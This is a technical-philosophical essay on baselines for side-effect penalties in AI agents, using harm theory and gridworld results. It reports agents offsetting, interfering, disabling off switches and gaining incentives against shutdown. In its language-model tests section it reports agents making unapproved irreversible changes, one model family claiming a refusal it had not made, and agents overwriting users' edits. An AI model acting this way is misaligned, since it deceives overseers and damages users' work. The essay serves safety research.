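When relative reachability is measured from the starting state, the robot's penalty is three times as large when the diner eats as when the robot takes the dish away. Truncated and absolute differences give the same figures in that column because nothing has become easier to reach than it was at the start. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that the choice between the two functions made little difference in their version. The last column uses the absolute difference and a comparison state in which the diner has already eaten, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting the diner eat.

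Unreachability is 1 in both rows because the belt carries the dish away from its first position whatever the robot does. A penalty that is the same for every action can't affect the choice between them. Unreachability avoids interference only because it doesn't measure how much the agent has changed, which is a serious fault in other worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also used the world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. Any push makes the starting state unreachable, so the penalty is as high for pushing the box to a recoverable place as for pushing it into a corner. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 there with every baseline, while those with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1.

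### Counting only what the agent caused

One repair is to model the penalty on the causal version of the temporal account, so that the robot is not penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the diner's meal. That version also handles Slow Decline, because the disease causes the patient's decline and the treatment does not.

Immerman rejects this account because of a case called Near Accident. A distracted driver is about to hit you as you cross the street. A bystander pushes you out of the way, and you fall and skin your knee. The push caused you to go from being happy and carefree to being in pain. But Immerman thinks the bystander did not harm you, all things considered, because the push saved your life. He concludes that causation alone can't determine which factors a baseline should hold constant.

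Suppose the bystander is a robot with no task reward at stake. Your welfare was 10 before the push, is 8 after it, and would have been 1 if the car had hit you.

| Penalty, with $\beta=1$ | Push | Stand still | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting state | 2 | 9 | Push |
| Only worsening that the robot caused | 2 | 0 | Stand still |
| Truncated difference from the inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | Tie |

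With the unrepaired penalty, a robot saves you from the car for the same reason that the robot in the restaurant takes the dish, which is to prevent a change from the starting state. The repair therefore removes the incentive to save you along with the incentive to take the dish.

Yan Kai Zhou defends the causal account in *What it means for an event to harm*, but restricts it to harm in one respect. Near Accident is then much less of a problem, since it is natural to say that the push harmed your knee. Zhou adds that an account of overall harm can easily be built from harms in single respects. But the most obvious way to do this, adding up the harms and benefits, would still make the push harmful overall. Your knee is worse than it was before, and nothing about you is better, because escaping the car only kept you alive. An agent choosing between pushing you and doing nothing needs a total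 of this kind, so Zhou's defence doesn't fix the penalty.

Zhou also takes no position on what causation is, relying on common-sense judgements about cases and assuming that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. A designer, however, has to give the agent a definite test for causation. The easiest one to program is whether the change would have happened without the agent, but that is itself a simple counterfactual theory, and it leads back to an inaction baseline.

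Another defence of before-and-after comparison separates suffering harm from being harmed by somebody. Unruh applies this distinction to a case very like Slow Decline, in which a drug slightly slows a dying patient's deterioration. On Unruh's view, the patient does suffer harm, since she is worse off than before, but it would be implausible to say that the doctor harmed her. The temporal account covers only the claim that she suffers harm. Zhou (2021), in *What it means to suffer harm*, defends the same kind of account while calling it the most unpopular one available.

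This seems partly right, and it suggests that the starting state is a useful baseline for detecting losses, whatever their cause. A hospital monitor, for example, should sound an alarm whenever a patient's condition worsens. But a side-effect penalty measured from the starting state reduces the agent's reward for every loss, as if the agent had caused it.

The temporal comparison is incomplete even as an account of suffering harm. Unruh describes a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so has suffered no harm by that comparison. Unruh therefore holds that a person suffers harm if she is in a bad state or if her well-being is lower than it was before. The starting-state baseline has the same gap. If somebody switches a robot on in a flooded kitchen, the flood is part of the baseline, and drying the floor counts as a change.

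The choice of earlier moment, which mattered in the case of Ana's bicycle, is also disputed. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh considers Cesar, whose well-being rises from 0 to 10 and then drops to 1. Unruh holds that the drop is bad for Cesar even though he ends up better off than he started.

An argument against counterfactual accounts of harm gives the starting-state baseline less direct support. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that these accounts fail in most ordinary cases of harm, because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, an inaction baseline will often lack a definite value outside a simulator. The starting state avoids this problem because a designer can record it. This doesn't answer Slow Decline or stop an agent from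 interfering, but it is a practical advantage that developers use when they test agents.

### When the starting state is a good guide

The starting state can also carry information about what people want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method, published by Rohin Shah and others in 2019, based on the assumption that people have already organised the world to suit themselves. The method uses the state of the world to derive an extra reward for avoiding side effects. For example, if a vase stands unbroken in a busy hall, people have probably been careful to walk round it.

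This evidence gets stronger each time people pass the vase without breaking it. Suppose that people who don't care about the vase have a 10% chance of breaking it on each pass, and that people who do care never break it. Careless people would leave it intact through 20 passes with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact after 20 passes should therefore be about 89% confident that people care about it. After a single pass, the robot should be only 53% confident.

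The dish on the belt is like the vase after one pass or none. It arrived a moment ago and is about to leave, so its position is almost no evidence of where anybody wants it to stay. The starting state is therefore informative about things that people have had time to rearrange and have left alone, but a poor guide to things in transit, such as food, deliveries, traffic and unfinished work. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's method, which uses the starting state as its baseline, to produce interference in changing environments.

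A designer can use the information in the starting state without making that state the baseline. In the discussion of the 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested that an agent could learn the weights in its deviation measure from how people have arranged the world. The agent would then learn from the starting state that vases matter, and the designer could still measure the agent's effects against inaction.

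None of this is needed where the agent is the only source of change, because the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are then the same, as in the box-pushing world. The starting state also worked well as a baseline in some less static tests. With every penalty that used it, the agent left the off switch alone, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. All of these penalties also did well in the Vase experiment, where some penalties with the initial inaction baseline failed.

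### Before-and-after tests of language-model agents

Some recent tests of language-model agents compare the system before and after the task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT records. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterward, a program compared the final database with the starting one, row by row, and checked the differences against a description of what counted as damage in that task.

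Khurdi first replayed identical runs to find out what changes by itself. Only the columns that record clock times changed, and the comparison excludes them. An agent that did nothing would leave the rest of the database unchanged, so the starting state is also the inaction baseline in this test. The agents never trained on the score, so it gave them no incentive to interfere.

All six model families did damage. In one task, an agent had to stop and wait for a board's approval before making an irreversible change. Llama 3.3 70B made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did so in 5 of 32. No model damaged the same task on every run, so a single clean run is weak evidence of safety. One model family made the forbidden change but wrote that it had refused. Anyone grading the transcripts would have recorded a safe refusal, and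 the damage was found only by comparing databases.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* instead uses a checker that extracts every successful write from the log of the agent's tool calls, replays those writes on the initial state, and looks for any that the user had not authorised. The log records what the agent did, which is much of the information the causal repair needs. A household robot's designer usually lacks this information. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised write. The checker determines whether a write was authorised but does not estimate how much harm it did.

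Neither test includes other people working on the same records, where a comparison with the starting state should mislead most. OpenAI observed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. According to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.76 for the previous model to 0.88.

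Reverting a user's edits resembles taking the dish off the belt, but the cause may be different. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), coding agents took turns on the same code. The experimenters showed some of them the history of earlier edits, to test whether knowing who had made a change would help them preserve it. These agents overwrote their predecessors' work more often than agents that weren't shown the history. Their transcripts suggest that they often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. An agent could make this mistake without any preference for the starting state.

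Agents don't always overwrite other people's work. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested how three command-line coding tools handle an edit made to a file while the agent is working on it. Of the three, only Claude Code has a write function that rejects changes based on an outdated reading of the file. Even so, the edit survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the agents reread the file or added their text at the end.

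The choice of starting point matters a great deal when agents share work. Suppose one agent adds 100 lines to a program and the next agent deletes them all. The deletion restores the original program, so a penalty for changes from that program would favour it. The shared-code study instead counted an overwrite whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added.

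## Should doing nothing replace the whole deployment or each single act?

A visitor gives you a set of golf clubs in the morning and smashes them in the afternoon. The visitor's actions over the whole day did you no harm, because you would also have no clubs if the visitor had done nothing all day. But the smashing did harm you, because you would still have the clubs if the visitor had done nothing in the afternoon.

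Immerman describes the opposite case in a footnote. Someone poisons your drink, changes their mind, and knocks the glass out of your hand, startling and slightly injuring you. You lose very little over the whole episode. Immerman says that knocking the glass away, taken alone, benefits you because it preempts the poisoning that the poisoner's former self had set in motion.

A philosopher can accept all of these verdicts. On Immerman's account, "doing nothing" covers only the period of the act in question, so one can consistently call the afternoon harmful and the day harmless. But the designer of a side-effect penalty needs one total for each course of action.

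Let a death count as 1, the slight injury as 0.05 and the clubs as 0.1. The whole-course penalty, which uses the initial inaction baseline, compares how you end up with how you would have ended up if the agent had never acted. The act-by-act penalty, which uses the stepwise baseline, compares what happens if the agent stops just after each act with what happens if it stops just before, then adds up the results.

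| What the agent does | Whole course, truncated | Whole course, absolute | Act by act, truncated | Act by act, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives you clubs | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gives you clubs, then smashes them | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Poisons your drink | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisons your drink, then knocks it away | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.95 |

With the whole-course penalty and the absolute difference, an agent that has given you clubs can lower its penalty by 0.1 if it smashes them. With the act-by-act penalty, an agent that has poisoned your drink gets no reduction in its penalty for saving you. If the difference is absolute, saving you adds another 0.95 to the penalty, so the agent has a reason to let you die.

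Smashing the clubs and knocking the glass away are both examples of offsetting, where an agent undoes its own earlier effects to return to the baseline. People want the kind of offsetting that knocks the glass away, but not the kind that smashes the clubs. The whole-course penalty can encourage both kinds, while the act-by-act penalty encourages neither.

The two penalties would agree if the differences kept their signs. Let $W_k$ be your welfare if the agent stops after its $k$-th act. The signed act-by-act total for $n$ acts is then

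$$(W_0-W_1)+(W_1-W_2)+\dots+(W_{n-1}-W_n)=W_0-W_n,$$

which is the whole-course loss. For the poisoned drink it is $1-0.95=0.05$. Truncation drops the negative terms, and the absolute difference turns them positive. Designers have a good reason not to keep the signs, though. Their measures mostly track what the agent can still do, and a signed measure of that kind would reward an agent for acquiring abilities.

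### The vase that goes back on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues produced the golf-club failure in an experiment. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off and loses none for moving around. Each run lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. The offsetting agent takes it off, collects the 50 points and puts it back on the belt, and the vase breaks.

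The initial inaction baseline is always a world in which the vase broke. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point for each step that the vase is safely off the belt. If it rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it alone, it loses 18 points by the end. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks three steps later, it loses about 3. It keeps the 50 points either way.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means a broken vase. All the penalties that used the starting-state or stepwise baseline did well. With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure.

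| Deviation measure, with initial inaction | Truncated difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | offsets | offsets |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | leaves the vase safe | offsets |
| Attainable utility, discounted | offsets some of the time | offsets |

Unreachability also produced offsetting with discounting but not without it. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the mixed result for attainable utility to the learning process, which probably had not converged.

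The undiscounted, truncated measure works because it counts only the states that the agent can no longer reach. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible and makes no state unreachable, so the agent has no penalty to undo, just as there is none for the gift of clubs in the first column of the earlier table. But an agent using this version of relative reachability, with the same baseline, also disabled the off switch in the shutdown experiment. The measure also can't penalise damage that the agent could repair but doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the stepwise baseline for designers who want to count reversible effects too.

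With that baseline, the agent incurs one penalty for moving the vase, at the same time as it earns the reward. Putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty.

### Effects that arrive late

The simple stepwise baseline has an obvious gap. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the penalty never registers the breakage. Designers therefore add an inaction rollout. For each source of value $x$, such as an auxiliary goal, Krakovna and colleagues replace the value of the present state with a discounted average over the forecast:

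$$RV_x(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing from step $t$ on. The penalty then compares the rollout from the actual state with the rollout from the baseline state:

$$d=\sum_x w_x\,f\big(RV_x(s'_t)-RV_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $w_x$ is a weight and $f$ is the truncated or absolute difference.

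Suppose the agent puts the vase on a belt where it will break two steps later. The only source of value is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 afterwards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The rollout from the actual state is worth $0.1\times(1+0.9)=0.19$, and the rollout from the baseline is worth 1. The agent immediately incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0 if the designer had left out the rollout. The penalty for a loss $n$ steps away is $\gamma^n$, so it would be only 0.12 if the vase broke after 20 steps. Turner and colleagues' original version compares the two forecasts at a single later step and does not count anything that happens after it.

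A rollout also assumes that the agent will never act again. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent deciding whether to jump would have to evaluate the jump without planning a landing. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. In the poisoned drink case, you are rescued and end up only 0.05 worse off than if the poisoner had done nothing, so the harm is 0.05 on the worse-than-nothing account. The rollout leaves out the rescue, so it gives the poisoning a penalty of 1.

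Under the formula, an agent can avoid this penalty by building the remedy into the act. If a door has a spring that closes it, the forecast after the agent opens it includes the door swinging shut. But the agent can avoid the penalty for unwanted offsetting in the same way. If one press of a button makes a machine lift the vase off the belt and later put it back, the long-run forecast is almost unchanged.

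### The door and the red light

Most doors have no such spring. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout includes the broken vase, and the agent incurs a penalty of, say, 1. Once the agent is outside, the vase is still whole but will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Walking off to the store adds no penalty. Closing the door first would save the vase, but it wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty, and with the absolute difference it would add another point, so the agent leaves the door open. With the initial inaction baseline, the outcome is compared with a house whose door never opened, and closing the door removes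 most of the difference.

The red-light example comes from a 2020 post on baselines by Krakovna, writing as Vika. A car has to travel along a straight road to a point B. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps going at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. There is a red light with a pedestrian crossing ahead. Suppose reaching B earns 10 points, stopping at the light loses 1 point for the delay, and the pedestrian's death counts as 1 and has weight $\beta$. Ignoring the trip's other effects, the agent's totals are as follows.

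| Choice | Stepwise, truncated | Stepwise, absolute | Initial inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | $10-\beta$ | $10-\beta$ | $10-\beta$ |
| Stop at the light, then drive on | $9-\beta$ | $9-2\beta$ | 9 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for the death when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, so driving through beats stopping at every value of $\beta$. The agent runs the light if $\beta$ is below 10 and never sets out if $\beta$ is above 10. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent stops whenever $\beta$ is greater than 1.

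Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) give a similar example in a footnote to *SafeLife 1.0*. If a driving agent's baseline is that it stopped acting one step ago, it may conclude that the least disruptive choice is to take its hands off the wheel.

Stuart Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed that a penalty needs some understanding of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more. Vika's reply seems right about the example, because if the car sets out at all, it runs the light no matter how much weight the penalty gives the pedestrian's life.

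### Paying for a finished task

An agent that opens a door to get to the store should close it afterward, but an agent that rescues a vase from a belt should not undo the rescue. Vika explains that opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, whereas keeping the vase whole is the purpose of taking it off the belt. Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. Vika proposes using initial inaction, which allows both kinds of offsetting, and relying on the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing effects that are part of the task.

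In the vase world, the agent would then earn a reward for every step the vase is whole, rather than 50 points for removing it from the belt. If the penalty for having rescued the vase is 1 point per step and the reward is 2, the agent gains by leaving the vase off the belt. The designer only has to say what counts as completing the task, not list everything the agent shouldn't do.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, the finished state can have side effects of its own. Suppose the task is to warm a room and the heater is slowly scorching the wall. A reward large enough to stop the agent from cooling the room again may also be large enough to make it accept the scorching. Second, many tasks have no finished state because the agent earns its reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

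Shutdown seems the most serious of these problems because it arises even when the designer has described the task perfectly. An agent that has rescued the vase and gains a net 1 point per step loses 10 points if somebody switches it off 10 steps early.

Vika also suggests a version that leaves the reward alone. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the designer restarts the inaction baseline from that moment. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, the baseline is doing nothing from then on. The vase stays safe in that baseline, so putting it back would incur a penalty. In the door example, the agent receives no reward before it reaches the store, so the baseline is still the house with its door shut, and the agent has a reason to close the door. The designer needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run to catch effects that have not happened yet.

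This version avoids the objections about scorched walls and shutdown, since the agent gets no reward for staying in a finished state. The objection about gradual rewards still applies. Vika assumes that rewards are sparse, but if an agent were rewarded at every step, its baseline would restart at every step, making it the same as the stepwise baseline. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for each parcel would have little reason to go back and shut the gate at the previous house.

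The initial inaction baseline also has the practical drawback that the designer must know how many steps have passed since the start to compute it. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state. Most reinforcement-learning methods assume that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Vika suggests drawing one baseline state at random from the forecast, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. Comparing whole plans requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout needs only a model of what follows from a no-op.

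Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline built on a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to offset anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This gives the right answer for both the door and the vase, but it could go wrong where the goal has bad consequences. For example, if the task is to light a fire in the hearth, smoke in the room is a consequence of success, so the rule would discourage the agent from opening a window to clear it. Lindner and colleagues say that how to extend the approach to tasks without a distinct goal is an open problem.

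Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend initial inaction. Their agent earns extra reward for each possible future task that both it and a reference agent that had done nothing could still complete. If the agent would need $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, so the agent gains nothing from being quicker than the reference agent. In deterministic worlds, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

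An exact version avoided both side effects and interference in the four small worlds where it was feasible. A neural-network approximation, which also ran on a fifth world, averaged between 0.12 and 1.04 side effects per run in the worlds that test for them. None of the five worlds contains a delayed effect like the open door or a rescue that the agent might undo, so the recommendation rests on the door example rather than an experiment.

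### An agent that restricts itself

Stuart Armstrong made a different criticism of the stepwise baseline in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. He calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. Such an agent is exploitable because it can lose reward to its environment and gain nothing in return.

In his example, a robot gets a reward of $r$ the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of $p$ for standing on a red button. The penalty for moving from $n$ steps away from the red button to $m$ steps away is $p\,|\gamma^n-\gamma^m|$. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red button. The detour takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from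 the red button.

Suppose the robot can also block itself from moving south for the next 40 turns, and that doing so takes no time. The red button lies to the south, so the block puts it almost out of reach. The robot incurs one penalty for that loss and can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty. With $r=2$, $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the totals are as follows.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
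|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | $2\gamma^8=0.86$ | $2(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)=0.50$ | 0.36 |
| Detour | $2\gamma^{46}=0.02$ | $2(\gamma^7-\gamma^{30})=0.87$ | −0.86 |
| Block, then direct route | $2\gamma^8=0.86$ | $\gamma^7-\gamma^{43}=0.47$ | 0.39 |

The robot gives up the option of going to the red button, which it would not have used, because the penalty depends on what it could have done. The advantage of restricting itself is small and depends on the discount. With $\gamma=0.95$, the robot would lose 0.59 with the block and only 0.32 on the direct route, so it would not restrict itself.

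Armstrong found that the other two baselines can produce the same behaviour. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, he traced the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do if it chose the best available actions, so removing an action changes the measurement. If the measure depended only on the state of the world, the penalty would be an ordinary reward function and the agent would have no motive for this behaviour. Armstrong adds that this is partly a matter of description, since a designer could describe the blocked robot as in a different state rather than as having fewer actions. One commenter pointed out that the trick works only if whoever computes the penalty takes the block into account.

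Time inconsistency is therefore a poor reason for choosing between the two inaction baselines. A penalty based only on your welfare would remove the inconsistency, but a poisoner with a stepwise baseline would still have no reason to knock the glass away.

### SafeLife and later work

The largest early test of an act-by-act penalty used SafeLife, a game that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. In Conway's game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and simple rules about its neighbours determine its next state. A SafeLife agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating some patterns or removing others. Green patterns earn nothing, and a careless agent tends to destroy them.

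In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents with an attainable utility penalty that compared each action with a no-op, which is a stepwise baseline. They measured side effects against an initial baseline, scoring how far the green cells at the end of each run differed from where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Because this score considers only the end of the run, it cannot distinguish an agent that leaves the cells alone from one that disturbs and then restores them.

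They used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares the resulting agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove red patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
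| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It avoided side effects well in the three static tasks but earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. This is further evidence against using the starting state as the baseline in a changing world.

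These were strong results for 2020, since SafeLife has billions of states and earlier tests had dozens. But the experimenters tested the agents on the same levels they had trained them on, and the agents stopped moving altogether when the penalty's weight was too high. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also unexpectedly worked worse than using one, although the earlier small worlds had needed about five.

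Turner's interest had already shifted. In the discussion of Vika's post, he said impact measures had two purposes: preventing very capable agents from seizing power and preventing ordinary damage. He thought the second was hopeless without the first, at least for superhuman agents. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the SafeLife experiments.

Most recent papers, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the act-by-act comparison. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the harm rate can't fall below zero at any step, so a later rescue doesn't offset earlier penalties, though it may still be worthwhile if it improves outcomes.

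*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the comparison to software agents that make payments, send emails and deploy code. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely next state of a designated outside system, compared with a no-op, and the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. An agent that can take back a database entry at no cost therefore has no charge to recover, much as in the undiscounted version of the vase experiment. Emailing a customer does have a side effect, because nobody can unsend the email.

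None of these papers settles which inaction baseline is better. Marklund and colleagues' November 2026 summary of research on side effects cites examples from 2017 to 2020.

### When every act changes everything

Both baselines assume that a harmless act leaves the world close to what it would have been without the act. This is false in a chaotic environment, where tiny disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action there leads to a state very different from the one that would have followed inaction.

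Suppose a task earns 10 points, crossing a room produces a deviation of 0.9, and crossing it and breaking a vase produces 0.95. With a penalty weight of 12, the penalty for crossing alone is 10.8, so the agent stays where it is. With a weight of 10, the penalty for crossing is 9 and breaking the vase adds only 0.5, so the agent breaks it if the shortcut is worth more than 0.5 points. Few weights, if any, would make the agent complete the task without breaking the vase.

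Lindner and colleagues separate typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. An agent can still be useful if a penalty rules out firing weapons, but not if it rules out moving. This problem would be worse for a more capable agent, because it could foresee more of the distant consequences of each step. Shorter rollouts would leave out those consequences, but they would also miss the vase falling from the tall building.

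One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. An agent that forecasts a shop's sales can work with total demand and ignore individual customers. This remedy is limited because a small disturbance can eventually alter large things such as the weather, and an advanced agent might change its own description of the world.

Wainwright and Eckersley faced this problem in SafeLife, where altering a single cell can change a whole region. They score an agent by comparing two collections of states instead of two single states. They let the game continue for 1,000 steps after the agent's run ends, do the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and measure how often each cell is alive in each collection. The score is the smallest total movement needed to turn one pattern of averages into the other. Two random regions with similar densities therefore get a small difference score even though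 none of their states match. The method takes a lot of computation, and Wainwright and Eckersley intend it for scoring finished runs. They leave open which baseline to use in training.

Lindner and colleagues, following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, propose something similar for the penalty, which would compare the probabilities of later states given the agent's actions with their probabilities given inaction. But averaging loses information that a baseline needs to prevent interference. Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, imagine a person who may walk into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want the agent to let the person break the vase when that would have happened anyway, and not to break it in the other 90% of cases. An agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged.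 To detect this, the designer would have to know what the person would have done on that occasion, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that out except in a simulator.

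## Can damage go unpenalised because something as bad would have happened anyway?

With an inaction baseline, an agent isn't penalised for changes that would have happened without it, such as the diner eating the sushi. But a robot can also smash a vase that was about to fall and incur almost no penalty, because the vase soon breaks in the baseline too. Philosophers call it preemption when one event brings about a bad outcome that another event would otherwise have caused. Immerman notes that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the concept of harm.

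In some examples, the person who does the damage would otherwise have done something worse, while in others an outside event was about to do the damage. A no-op baseline still penalises the damage in the first kind of example, but not in the second.

### The agent's own worse alternative

In one example, the basketball coach Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't used techniques he learned in anger management. On the usual counterfactual account he benefits Phil, and on the worse-than-nothing account he harms him, just as the two accounts disagreed when Ben bopped Ana instead of pulling her hair. Nearly everyone would agree that Knight harmed Phil.

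Hanna reaches the same verdict by comparing what Knight did with what he would have done without the fundamental intention behind it, which was to hurt Phil. Immerman replies with a variant in which Knight believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If Knight hadn't wanted to hurt Phil, he would have used the bat to try to improve Phil's character, and Phil would have been even worse off. Hanna's comparison then implies that Knight didn't harm Phil, while comparison with a no-op still counts the harm because it doesn't depend on what Knight would have wanted.

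For the same reason, a side-effect penalty with a no-op baseline handles the Knight case easily. An inaction rollout excludes the agent's other plans. If the designer instead used the agent's current policy for the forecast, as Lindner and colleagues suggest, those plans would be included. After one idle step, Knight's policy would have him dismember Phil, so choking Phil would again count as an improvement.

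Hanna adds that the verdict depends on how much control Knight has. If Knight could only stop himself from dismembering Phil by choking him, Hanna thinks the choking would benefit Phil overall. A robot can be in a similar position. Suppose its arm is already swinging a crate at Phil's head, and it can only deflect the crate into his leg. Doing nothing would lead to the head injury, so the stepwise baseline with a truncated difference gives no penalty for the leg injury. Under the initial inaction baseline, the crate never left the floor, so the robot receives the full penalty for the leg injury.

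### Damage that was coming anyway

In Ben Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley objects that the heart attack obviously harmed Batman, even though he would have died a moment later anyway. A case with two thieves raises the same problem for actions. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If Alice had done nothing, Bob would still have lost his clubs.

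Now suppose that a vase will fall off a shelf $n$ steps from now, and that a robot would save time by smashing it. Let the vase be worth 1 while it is whole and 0 afterwards. Under the stepwise baseline with the rollout formula of Krakovna and colleagues, the forecast is worth 0 if the robot smashes the vase. If the robot does nothing, the vase stands for $n$ more steps, and the forecast is worth

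$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k=1-\gamma^n.$$

The penalty is the difference, $1-\gamma^n$. It would be 1 for a vase that would have stood indefinitely, so the robot receives the following fraction of the full penalty.

| Steps until the vase would fall | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

These figures follow from the formula, though Krakovna and colleagues don't work them out. We can use them to predict when the robot will smash a vase. Suppose smashing the vase saves the robot 1 point and $\beta$ is 10, so that smashing a safe vase incurs a 10-point penalty. With $\gamma=0.95$, the robot should smash the vase if it would fall within two steps and go round it otherwise. With $\beta$ at 3, it should smash any vase that would fall within seven steps. A larger $\beta$ shortens this window, but it also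 increases the penalties for everything else the robot does.

The rollout reduces the penalty. If the designer compared only the two present states, the vase would be broken in one and whole in the other, and the robot would receive the full penalty. But then delayed damage would go unpenalised. The version that compares the two forecasts at a single later step does worst here, because the robot receives no penalty for breaking a vase that would have fallen before that step.

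The other two baselines don't help much. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the vase will fall after five steps. Under these two baselines, the robot loses 1 point for every step in which the actual vase is broken and the baseline vase is whole. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalised once, with $\gamma=0.95$.

| Baseline | Smash it at once | Let it fall | Extra cost of smashing, as a share of the cost for a safe vase |
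|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| Initial inaction | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Stepwise inaction with rollout | 0.23 | 0 | 23% |

The temporal account correctly counts smashing the vase as harm, since it leaves the vase worse than it was before. But a robot with the starting-state baseline incurs nearly the same penalty if the vase falls by itself, so it has little reason not to smash it first. It does have a strong reason to catch the vase, because it would then incur no penalty. Catching the vase is interference again, though here the owner would welcome it.

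None of the test worlds in the paper by Krakovna and colleagues lets an agent gain by destroying something that would have been destroyed anyway. The closest has a vase on a conveyor belt, but the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. A direct test would put the vase on the agent's shortest route, vary the time until it falls, and check whether the agent starts smashing it at the predicted point.

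### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues describe another form of the problem as a weakness of their own baseline. An agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it took a no-op at any moment, the car would leave the road and crash, spilling the coffee inside. The agent therefore receives no penalty if it spills the coffee itself. By the formula above, if the crash would come two steps after the agent let go of the wheel, the agent would receive about 10% of the full penalty with $\gamma=0.95$.

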